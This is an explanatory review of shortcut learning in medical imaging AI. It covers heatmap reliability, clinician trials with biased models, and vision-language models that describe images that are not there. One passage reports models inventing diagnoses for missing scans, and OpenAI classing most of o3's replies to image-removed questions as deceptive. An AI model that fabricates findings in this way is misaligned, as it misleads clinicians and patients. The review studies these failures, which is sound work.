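In the chest X-ray test, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs. All but 50 of the 10,000 training films showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers added films that broke the pattern.

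A simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from the internal features of the first design with an AUROC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one. Both networks encoded sex about equally well, so this popular check could not have distinguished them, although OSCAR did.

Once the trait is recorded, though, comparing accuracy across groups is a simpler test. The biased network was only about 26% accurate in the worst of the four groups formed by sex and diagnosis, which exposes the problem without any heatmaps. OSCAR adds a map of where the shortcut lies, but on X-rays that map was diffuse. When the researchers used it to turn down the suspect regions inside the network, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% in the first network design and fell slightly in the other. With photographs of faces, where the network had learned to predict hair colour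 from gender, the same correction raised the first design's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. The method also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same anatomy in every image.

### Several shortcuts in one data set

OSCAR gives each network a single profile for the whole data set, but the shortcut groups that Achara and colleagues described in August 2026 keep the results separate for each image. The program makes the same three-way comparison and produces two maps per image, showing which regions support agreement with the trait network and which support agreement with the reference network. It then groups images with similar pairs of maps. On chest X-rays, the maps for sex concentrated on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the maps for the diagnosis highlighted the lungs.

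To check whether the groups were useful, the researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors, so an auditor can at least use the groups to decide which images to look at first.

They also hid one eighth of each film, choosing the regions from the group maps or at random. The table gives the results for chest X-rays. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups formed by sex and diagnosis.

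| Hidden regions | Vision transformer: accuracy, gap | Convolutional network: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8%, 36.9 points | 76.5%, 41.4 points |
| Shortcut regions | 80.9%, 29.6 points | 77.0%, 35.5 points |
| Diagnosis regions | 68.5%, 58.3 points | 72.5%, 46.8 points |
| Random regions | 73.3%, 60.1 points | 75.0%, 35.7 points |

Hiding the regions the map marked as shortcuts made the transformer fairer and slightly more accurate, which is good evidence that the map was right. Hiding random regions narrowed the gap just as much for the convolutional network, so its improvement is little evidence for the map. On slides of lymph-node tissue, where the shortcut was the medical centre, hiding the supposed shortcut regions widened the gap for both types of network. Staining and scanner differences affect the whole slide, so covering part of it doesn't remove them.

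The maps can also highlight regions that the audited network does not rely on. A region can count towards the shortcut because the audited network and the trait network both give it less importance than the reference network would predict.

Like OSCAR, the method tests one recorded trait at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest first using software to search for groups of images on which a network does badly, then testing whatever trait those images share. The search would then have to find the unsuspected shortcut, and it doesn't use heatmaps. If it relies on the network's errors, it will miss any shortcut that gives the right answer throughout the test set.

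## Does a plausible heatmap mean a prediction can be trusted?

Many hospitals and developers want to know whether a prediction deserves more trust when its heatmap looks right. That question involves three claims: that heatmaps mark the areas radiologists would mark, that a model with sensible heatmaps will work at other hospitals, and that a sensible heatmap means the prediction is probably correct. Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers have tested them separately.

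### Do heatmaps mark what radiologists mark?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set came with outlines of collapsed lungs, the other with boxes around pneumonia. The researchers treated each heatmap as a classifier of pixels, which should score pixels inside the marked area above those outside it. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect heatmap. (They avoided the AUROC because the marked areas are small, and a mass of easy background pixels can inflate it.)

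They compared the heatmaps with the output of networks trained specifically to locate the disease. They also used a much cruder baseline, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
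| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline contains no information about the individual patient, yet it beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. A heatmap can therefore overlap with the disease fairly well just by covering the places where it usually occurs.

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, matched the experts best on both sets. But it failed the randomisation test on both because its heatmaps depended too little on what the network had learned. Even after the researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers, the new heatmaps resembled the originals more than heatmaps of two different films resembled each other.

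Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice and compared the heatmaps from the two runs. On the collapsed-lung films, the structural similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, while the outputs of two networks trained to outline the disease had a similarity of 0.98. In the experiment with planted hospital tags, SmoothGrad maps from networks with and without the shortcut had a similarity of 0.39. The 0.18 on the collapsed-lung films shows that two training runs can differ by more than that with no planted difference, although the two experiments used different images and networks.

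*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) added a human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from CheXpert, and three others marked the same X-rays independently. The researchers then measured how well seven heatmap methods and the second group of radiologists matched the first group's outlines. One measure was overlap, the area shared by both outlines divided by the total area they cover. The other was the hit rate, the share of findings where the heatmap's most intense point, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the first group's outline.

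The best heatmaps generally came from Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121. According to the 2022 version of the preprint, their overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and their hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings.

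The result for medical devices is the most relevant to shortcuts. The network recognised films with devices very well (AUROC 0.969), but the heatmap's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. This may be partly because tubes and wires are thin and Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. Still, if the heatmap often misses devices when the network is trained to find them, it could easily miss a device that a network uses as a shortcut to predict something else.

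Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault when a heatmap is badly placed. If a model uses shortcuts, a faithful heatmap should disagree with the radiologists. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues regard agreement with experts as a weak criterion for a similar reason. They still had seven radiologists judge heatmaps of muscle scans, and found the maps lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

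Heatmaps from newer networks still locate findings less reliably than radiologists do. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported that, on 520 of the CheXpert findings, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results varied widely between findings. The DenseNet's heatmaps located 96% of enlarged hearts in films from the hospital that supplied its training data, but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in films from Vietnam.

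Changing the model can improve the heatmap. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) cut each film into 64 squares, scored every square separately with the same network, and averaged the scores. The heatmap displays the 64 scores, so it shows exactly how much each square contributed. Their model classified about as well as a standard network (AUROC 0.907 against 0.908) and raised the hit rate from 0.376 with Grad-CAM to 0.485, which is still less than half. The design should also help to expose local shortcuts such as markers, because the heatmap would show the contribution of the marker's square, but it would not help to expose global shortcuts such as sharpness.

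### Do sensible heatmaps mean that a model will work elsewhere?

If models fail at new hospitals because they look at the wrong parts of the film, training them to look at the right parts should improve both their heatmaps and their performance. Viviano and colleagues started out expecting this. They tested several training methods that use a mask, an outline of the area that matters. Three of them illustrate the range:

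- *Masked training* scrambles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees a usable background during training.
- *GradMask* shows the network the whole film, but adds a penalty to the loss when the input gradient is large outside the mask.
- *ActDiff* also uses the whole film, and penalises the network when its internal features change after the outside has been scrambled. The loss becomes the usual loss + *λ*‖*o*(*x*_masked) − *o*(*x*)‖, where *o* stands for the internal features and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

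On the synthetic images of crosses, an ordinary network had learned the position of a box and scored an AUROC of 0. Networks with better heatmaps also performed better on these images. The one exception was masked training, which produced networks that counted the crosses correctly but whose heatmaps still highlighted the box.

The researchers then built two harder tests from real X-rays. In one, networks had to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the ill patients in training came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH archive. In the other, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the ill patients in training were X-rayed in the same projection. The test films reversed these proportions. The table shows the AUROC on the test films and how much the heatmap, here the input gradient, overlapped with the mask.

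| Training | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, with shortcut | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked, with shortcut | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| GradMask, with shortcut | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff, with shortcut | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

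For enlarged hearts, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the AUROC and the heatmaps, as the researchers had hoped. But masked training gave the highest AUROC of the networks trained with the shortcut, even though its heatmaps were no better than the ordinary network's.

In the pneumonia results, overlap was a poor guide to performance. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask raised the overlap to 0.17, the same as for the ordinary network trained without the shortcut, but it performed at chance while the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.76. Average overlap alone could not distinguish these two models.

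Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that heatmaps can be used to diagnose overfitting. But their evidence doesn't show that heatmaps and performance are unrelated. The data sets were small, the reversals were extreme, and the mask for enlarged hearts was only a circle that excluded the edges of the film. The overlaps for pneumonia were all too low for much of a pattern to appear. A network could also have found a shortcut inside the mask, such as the shape of the chest in an AP film, which would lower its score while its heatmap stayed within the mask.

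### Does a sensible heatmap mean that this prediction is right?

In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quoted Saporta and colleagues as saying that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The team's main comparison hadn't tested this directly, because it used only films in which the network had correctly found the disease. To learn whether a heatmap can show that a prediction is trustworthy, researchers need to compare heatmaps of right and wrong predictions.

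Chapagai and colleagues did this on a large scale. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH archive and tested them on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 films from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each film for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 decisions per network. A finding counted as flagged when the network's score for it exceeded a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a warning of likely errors would have been useful.

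To measure how sensible a heatmap looked, the researchers had software outline the lungs and heart and drew a region around them. They then calculated

*E* = (share of the heatmap's importance inside the region) ÷ (share of the image inside the region).

If the chest region fills 60% of the film and receives 90% of the importance, *E* is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the film has an *E* of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tightly cropped film would otherwise seem to have a better heatmap.

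They compared *E* with the network's confidence (how far its score was from the threshold). For each measure, they calculated the probability that a random correct flag had a higher value than a random wrong one. This is an AUROC for detecting errors, so 0.5 means the measure is no better than chance. They also fitted an error detector on half of the NIH test patients, using the network's confidence and whether its score changed when the film was mirrored. They then tested whether adding *E* improved the detector. The table shows the Grad-CAM results for flagged findings.

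| Site | DenseNet: *E* alone | DenseNet: confidence alone | DenseNet: change from adding *E* | Transformer: *E* alone | Transformer: change from adding *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, and *E* predicted them less well. Adding *E* to confidence barely improved the prediction, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For flags, *E* was almost uncorrelated with confidence, even though a class activation map only rearranges the class score. *E* therefore contained separate information, but very little of it helped predict whether a flag was right.

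For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding *E* made the error detector worse, even though *E* alone reached 0.618. At the NIH, among otherwise similar flags, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector gave *E* a small negative weight. In Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps went with correct flags, so this weight had the wrong sign. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the hospitals, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

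The most likely explanation is the mix of findings. Suppose heatmaps for enlarged hearts are always concentrated on the chest and heatmaps for nodules are less so. If most flags for enlarged hearts are right at a hospital and most flags for nodules are wrong, *E* will seem to predict correctness there, even if it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding. It will seem to predict errors at a hospital with the opposite pattern. Within single findings, the DenseNet's median AUROC for *E* was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance.

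When the researchers fitted the detector to a hospital's own patients, *E* received a positive weight in Hanoi but still didn't significantly improve the detection of wrong flags. If the Hanoi hospitals had kept only the half of the DenseNet's flags with the highest confidence, the share of wrong flags would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest *E* would have lowered it only to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by *E* was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

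Heatmaps were more informative about missed findings. When the DenseNet had not flagged a finding, a heatmap concentrated on the chest made it more likely that the finding was there, contrary to what a reader reassured by the heatmap would expect. Most of these missed findings had evidence in the right place but scored just under the threshold. Fitting the detector to local patients at Stanford improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. This requires labelled local cases, which Chapagai and colleagues think hospitals would do better to use for resetting the thresholds. With its NIH threshold, the DenseNet found less than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) at Stanford, although it still ranked patients well (AUROC 0.83).

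The study's main limit is that *E* is a crude measure of plausibility. A heatmap over the left lung scores well even if the disease is in the right lung, and so does one over a chest drain. In the example above, *E* also cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, so heatmaps that all lie mostly within the chest will have similar values. A radiologist might notice differences that *E* misses. Some of the NIH labels, which software had extracted from written reports, were wrong, so some flags counted as errors there may have been correct. At the other two sites, several radiologists had agreed on the labels, and the result was no better. The study is therefore good evidence against automatically checking whether the heatmap lies in the chest, but it did not test doctors reading the heatmaps.

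### Can doctors use heatmaps to catch a biased model?

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, The Hospitalist reports. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy (HealthDay News, 2023). Six came with AI predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

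The explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray. Some models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The accurate models raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not make up for the loss.

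In this study, the biased models' heatmaps looked medically unsound because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician would have had to notice that the model was highlighting bone, work out that it was using age as a shortcut, and then disregard its prediction. The study shows that a heatmap can expose a shortcut and still fail as a safeguard because the reader doesn't act on it. The clinicians were responding to written cases in a survey, so they might have been more careful, or more hurried, with a real patient.

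Wrong advice from software can mislead even very experienced radiologists. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably built trust.

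Heatmaps don't seem to weaken this effect much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with added numerical information reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers who ran the experiment had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so a confusing heatmap algorithm can't explain the failure.

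Doctors may also fail to consult an explanation when they most need it. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary of *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), physicians spent no more time looking at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. But each case had the same explanations either way, so they gave no extra sign that the advice was unsafe. The unsafe advice was also deliberately extreme, and many physicians could presumably have recognised it without help.

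### Studies in which explanations helped

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models, most of them heatmaps. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but more trust is an improvement only if the prediction is right. The evidence is also limited, since 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

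When doctors perform better with a prediction and a heatmap than they do alone, the improvement may come from the prediction and not the heatmap. Jin and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in one of the better studies in the review. They had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only the first and last figures, the heatmaps would have appeared to cause the whole six-point gain.

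Results from two clinical evaluations differed, but the tasks were so different that the results don't really conflict. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 chest X-rays, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. At three centres, a system that grades narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound video, with explanations in real time, significantly improved diagnosis.

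The most favourable results for heatmaps come from a tool that recognises genetic syndromes in photographs of faces. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) measured how clinicians' confidence changed after they saw the AI's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. A useful safeguard should have this effect, raising trust in good predictions and lowering it in bad ones. However, the standard errors were large, and the researchers say they need more participants to confirm the pattern.

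Other favourable results can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the participants saw only correct advice. Anything that persuaded them to follow the AI would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice.

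Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions on cases chosen because the AI had misclassified them. The two successful studies replaced the usual heatmap with explanations that made doctors compare alternatives. One showed them similar past cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and the other gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both of these studies had 16 or fewer participants, so the designs are promising but not yet well established.

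Average accuracy can also hide harm, because a heatmap may lead doctors to correct some decisions but get others wrong. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often decisions change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In Jin and colleagues' study of neurosurgeons, 31% of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong.

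## Do models that explain images in words have the same problem?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, it might reply that a hazy patch at the base of the right lung suggests infection. Like a heatmap, this explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, even though it names the feature as well as the place.

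In the usual design, a vision network turns the image into a set of features, and a connecting layer converts these into the kind of numbers a language model uses to represent words. The language model takes these numbers and the question as input and writes its reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. The question alone can make some continuations likely, so the reply does not have to depend on the image.

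### Reasons in a radiologist's words

Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, proposed written explanations partly because earlier explanation methods were often overly reassuring. They collected more than 38,000 explanations from radiologists' reports to train models on. This training rewards a model for writing what a radiologist would have written, whether or not the model used the same evidence.

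*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The study's network chose a finding first and then wrote an explanation for it, so wrong findings came with explanations too. Each of 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's finding, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

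Participants liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same network made all the predictions. When the AI was wrong, their own accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. The most misleading explanations were those that radiologists had rated as fairly accurate, so a true description of the film can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

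### Describing images that aren't there

Leaving out the image is a simple way to test whether a model's written explanation depends on it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching the images or saying they were missing. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

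The models described missing images in detail. When asked about a brain scan that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported a bright area on the left side and diagnosed a stroke. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In a separate test, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, repeating this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model reported diseases far more often than normal results, and many of those diseases, such as heart attack and melanoma, would need urgent follow-up. A failed upload could therefore lead to an alarming report that looks the same as one based on a real image.

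The researchers also gave four models six standard benchmarks with the images removed, much as others had blacked out the lungs in COVID-19 films. They calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

The average mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, was 70% to 80%. This score needs a baseline because guessing also produces correct answers. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gets about 50% right, so a model with 70% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 71% even if it learned nothing from the text. The scores also vary considerably. Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on three of the benchmarks when the images were removed, based on the counts that Asadi and colleagues give.

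They also trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The comparison favoured the small model because its training questions came from the same benchmark. The result shows that a model can work out many ReXVQA answers from the wording of the questions and the answer options, and that a text-only model can write a convincing account of an X-ray.

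### Being told to guess

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks. On one, a general academic test with 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

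They suggest that the model reasons differently in the two conditions, and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it answers as if an image were present. If so, asking a model to guess will fail to identify many questions that can be answered from the text alone. But the evidence comes from one model, which was also told to give a written reason when guessing, and this could have affected its answers.

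Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, examined the internals of two smaller models and proposed two mechanisms. A model may answer from language patterns, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. Cleaning up the text of a benchmark would address only the first. They call this a hypothesis, and they labelled replies indirectly, treating one as mirage-like if the model gave much the same answer with and without the image. That would also happen if the image confirmed a good guess.

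### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, tests every compared model without images and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. The table shows accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
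| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The method also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them. Even a benchmark whose text gave no clues to the answers would therefore lose about half its questions. In the remaining questions, the text led every model to a wrong answer, so the cleaned scores probably understate how well the models read images. Asadi and colleagues advise using these scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

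### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. They show that

loss of the best model that ignores the image − loss of the best model overall = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

where the right-hand side is the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for 95% of the training images. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20, so learning to read the images can lower the loss by at most 0.20. If the answers were evenly split, it could save up to 0.69. Training data also rarely include questions with a missing image, so nothing teaches the model how to respond to one.

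Developers can add such cases to training. OpenAI removed images and other necessary content from some training requests for GPT-5 and rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't do the task. When OpenAI tested models on questions about charts with the images removed, it classified 9% of the replies from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. GPT-5 still described missing images in tests by Asadi and colleagues, so the improvement seems to depend on the questions and settings.

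Ahmed and colleagues trained ten openly available models to decline when they received a blank or wrong image. Mirages made up 45% to 88% of replies to such images before the training and 3% to 18% after it. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, which is also the mistake that hospital staff would find hardest to notice. The trained models also sometimes declined valid images. Across four training runs of one model, the share of valid images declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

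The problem persists in general use. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, tested 28 models without images and reports that only 9.2% of the replies explicitly mentioned that a necessary image was missing.

### Does the model use an image it has?

Even if a benchmark's questions can be answered from the text alone, a model may still use the image when it gets one. A radiologist could also guess many answers from the questions but would still look at the film. The critic Gary Marcus took the findings as evidence of something "deeply wrong" and, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper "damning". But Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

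An earlier test showed both effects. For *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly without the images, well above the 20% expected from guessing, and 66.3% with them. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the safer response.

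To find out what a model does with an image, researchers have to change the image and keep the question the same. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced each X-ray with one from another patient that had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. A model whose answers tracked the finding perfectly would keep every correct answer when the label stayed the same and change every one when the label was reversed.

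| Model | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed when the film was swapped, but hardly more often when the new film had a different label. The other three models used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the new film made the opposite answer correct.

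Removing the image would not have sorted the models this way. Without an X-ray, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers, yet both used the X-ray when they had it. (Shown a photograph of a cat, Gemma often replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".)

A model can use the image without using the signs of disease, since a swapped film also differs in age, scanner and much else. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore covered the region that radiologists had marked and compared the effect with covering a similar area elsewhere in the chest. Covering the marked region changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, while covering the other area changed 9.6%. For Qwen the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, so its answers depended only slightly more on the marked region than on the other area.

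### Erasing the lesion

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise test of nine commercial models, run in November 2026. The researchers took 219 images with a lesion, including X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy frames, and used software to fill in the lesion with matching tissue. As a control, they used the same software to fill in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model that only detects editing would react equally to both edits. The table shows three of the commercial models and MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on images edited in this way.

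| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Reports the lesion after erasure | Reports a lesion in unedited lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

When the researchers replaced the whole image with plain grey, none of the nine commercial models reported a lesion. All nine asked for a better image, probably in part because the instructions offered that option. The models would therefore have passed a blank-image test, even though they reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions.

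Some of those reports may have been correct, because erasing a lesion can leave traces. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. In the 20 images they judged free of it, the commercial models reported it 43% of the time. The sample is small, but leftover traces are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The models may have been responding to the surrounding tissue or to an instrument in view, which would be the same kind of shortcut as the chest drain.

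MedScope-4B's low figure suggests that training on edited images can help, but the benefit didn't carry over to unedited ones. The model did no better than the one it was built from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without, both from the same patient's video. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital.

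These experiments check only a yes-or-no answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a way to also test the reasons a model gives for its answer. A program picks a feature cited in the explanation, edits it in the image, and asks the question again. In one case, it replaced a strung surface with a solid one, and the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The method depends on choosing the right feature to edit, and an earlier version, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), found that the choice of language model for that step affected the results. The equivalent test on an X-ray would be to remove a hazy patch mentioned in the explanation and see whether the next explanation still mentions it.

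## What can tests on data sets and new hospitals detect?

A team can find many shortcuts in hospital records before training a model, so it can start with a few simple tables from those records and leave the slower, more expensive tests for later.

### Tables before training

The first step is to count the ill and healthy patients for each hospital, scanner, projection, sex and age group. In the earlier two-source example, a table of diagnosis by source would have two empty cells out of four, and no later test on those films alone could fully separate the effects of the disease from those of the source. The check takes minutes, and many early COVID-19 collections would have failed it.

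Most links are weaker than that, and a team needs some way to rank them. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present an audit tool called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed. It gives each recorded attribute two scores. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

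utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*),

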